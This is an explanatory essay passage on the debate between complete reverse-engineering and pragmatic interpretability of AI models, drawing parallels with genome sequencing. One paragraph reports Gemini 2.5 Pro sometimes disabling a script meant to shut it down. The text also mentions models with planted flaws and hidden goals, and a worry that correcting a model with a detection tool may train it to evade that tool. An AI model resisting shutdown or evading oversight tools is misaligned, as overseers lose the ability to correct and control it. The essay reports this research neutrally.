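These differences matter to a current dispute about which models researchers should study. ARC thinks the field has invested too little in "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with partly understanding very complex ones. Because language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, ARC considers understanding AlgZoo's small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. It says networks with a few hundred parameters should become easy to understand first. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running random examples, and says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

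A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers fully understand one-layer models before moving on to two layers, and then to four. Genome biologists never followed such a strict order. The worm groups had nearly finished their map before anyone had sequenced a yeast chromosome, and the American pilot projects for human sequencing began when the worm sequence was less than half finished. If biologists had waited for each genome to be complete, the worm's last two internal gaps would have held up work on the human genome until 2005.

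Another option is to build models that are easier to understand, such as the sparsely connected transformers mentioned earlier. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most of the weights to zero during training, then remove everything a particular task doesn't need. *An Ambitious Vision* compares the resulting circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the 2022 researchers had to explain a model they were given.

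The essay's author doesn't expect this method to work directly on frontier models, the most capable of the day. The plan is to make an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. That is close to the genomic idea of a pilot. Google DeepMind's team has seen progress on such models but no sign that they will become efficient enough at the frontier. The hydatidiform mole is a partial parallel, since biologists also made their task easier by choosing cells with only one version of each chromosome. But the mole's DNA was still human, while a sparse transformer is a different network from the one people use.

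Google DeepMind's team now prefers to work on current large models and to judge methods by whether they solve a practical task. It wants to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and it wants results within about ten years, especially the next two to five. The team was disappointed by the progress of complete reverse-engineering, including its own, and found that it could easily fool itself without a practical test, as it did with the autoencoders.

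In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers started with the simplest method, which was to read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

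The team does not consider toy models, very small language models or models with planted flaws generally useful for exploration, because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks" that don't generalise. It allows exceptions for projects with a convincing purpose. Its own list of good practical tasks includes finding the hidden goal of a model with a planted flaw, so it faces the problem of artificial test cases too.

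Most of the replies concern what this approach gives up. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen downstream measure improves. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that a complete understanding might guarantee, for example, that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what the pragmatic approach could offer that is as important. *An Ambitious Vision* compares shallow methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which gives no warning of when the fix will fail. A commenter adds that developers who use a detection tool to correct a model may inadvertently train it to evade the tool.

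Other critics doubt that complete understanding is possible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* cites more than a decade of research as evidence that it is not. Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision* argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that answering even one question reliably requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. Forecasts by people in the field differ widely. Ho expects researchers to fully decode neural networks by 2028, while Nanda, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

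The two sides agree more about what to do than these forecasts suggest. Google DeepMind's team wants some researchers to continue with complete reverse-engineering, as one bet among several. It disagrees with *An Ambitious Vision* mainly about how to measure progress. The team would judge all work by its results on practical tasks, while the essay favors increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the network.

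Maynard Olson worried that nobody would finish the human sequence once a useful draft existed. The same worry applies to interpretability researchers who accept partial explanations for now. It is more serious for them because they have no standard for a finished explanation comparable to the one sequencers had agreed on for a finished genome.
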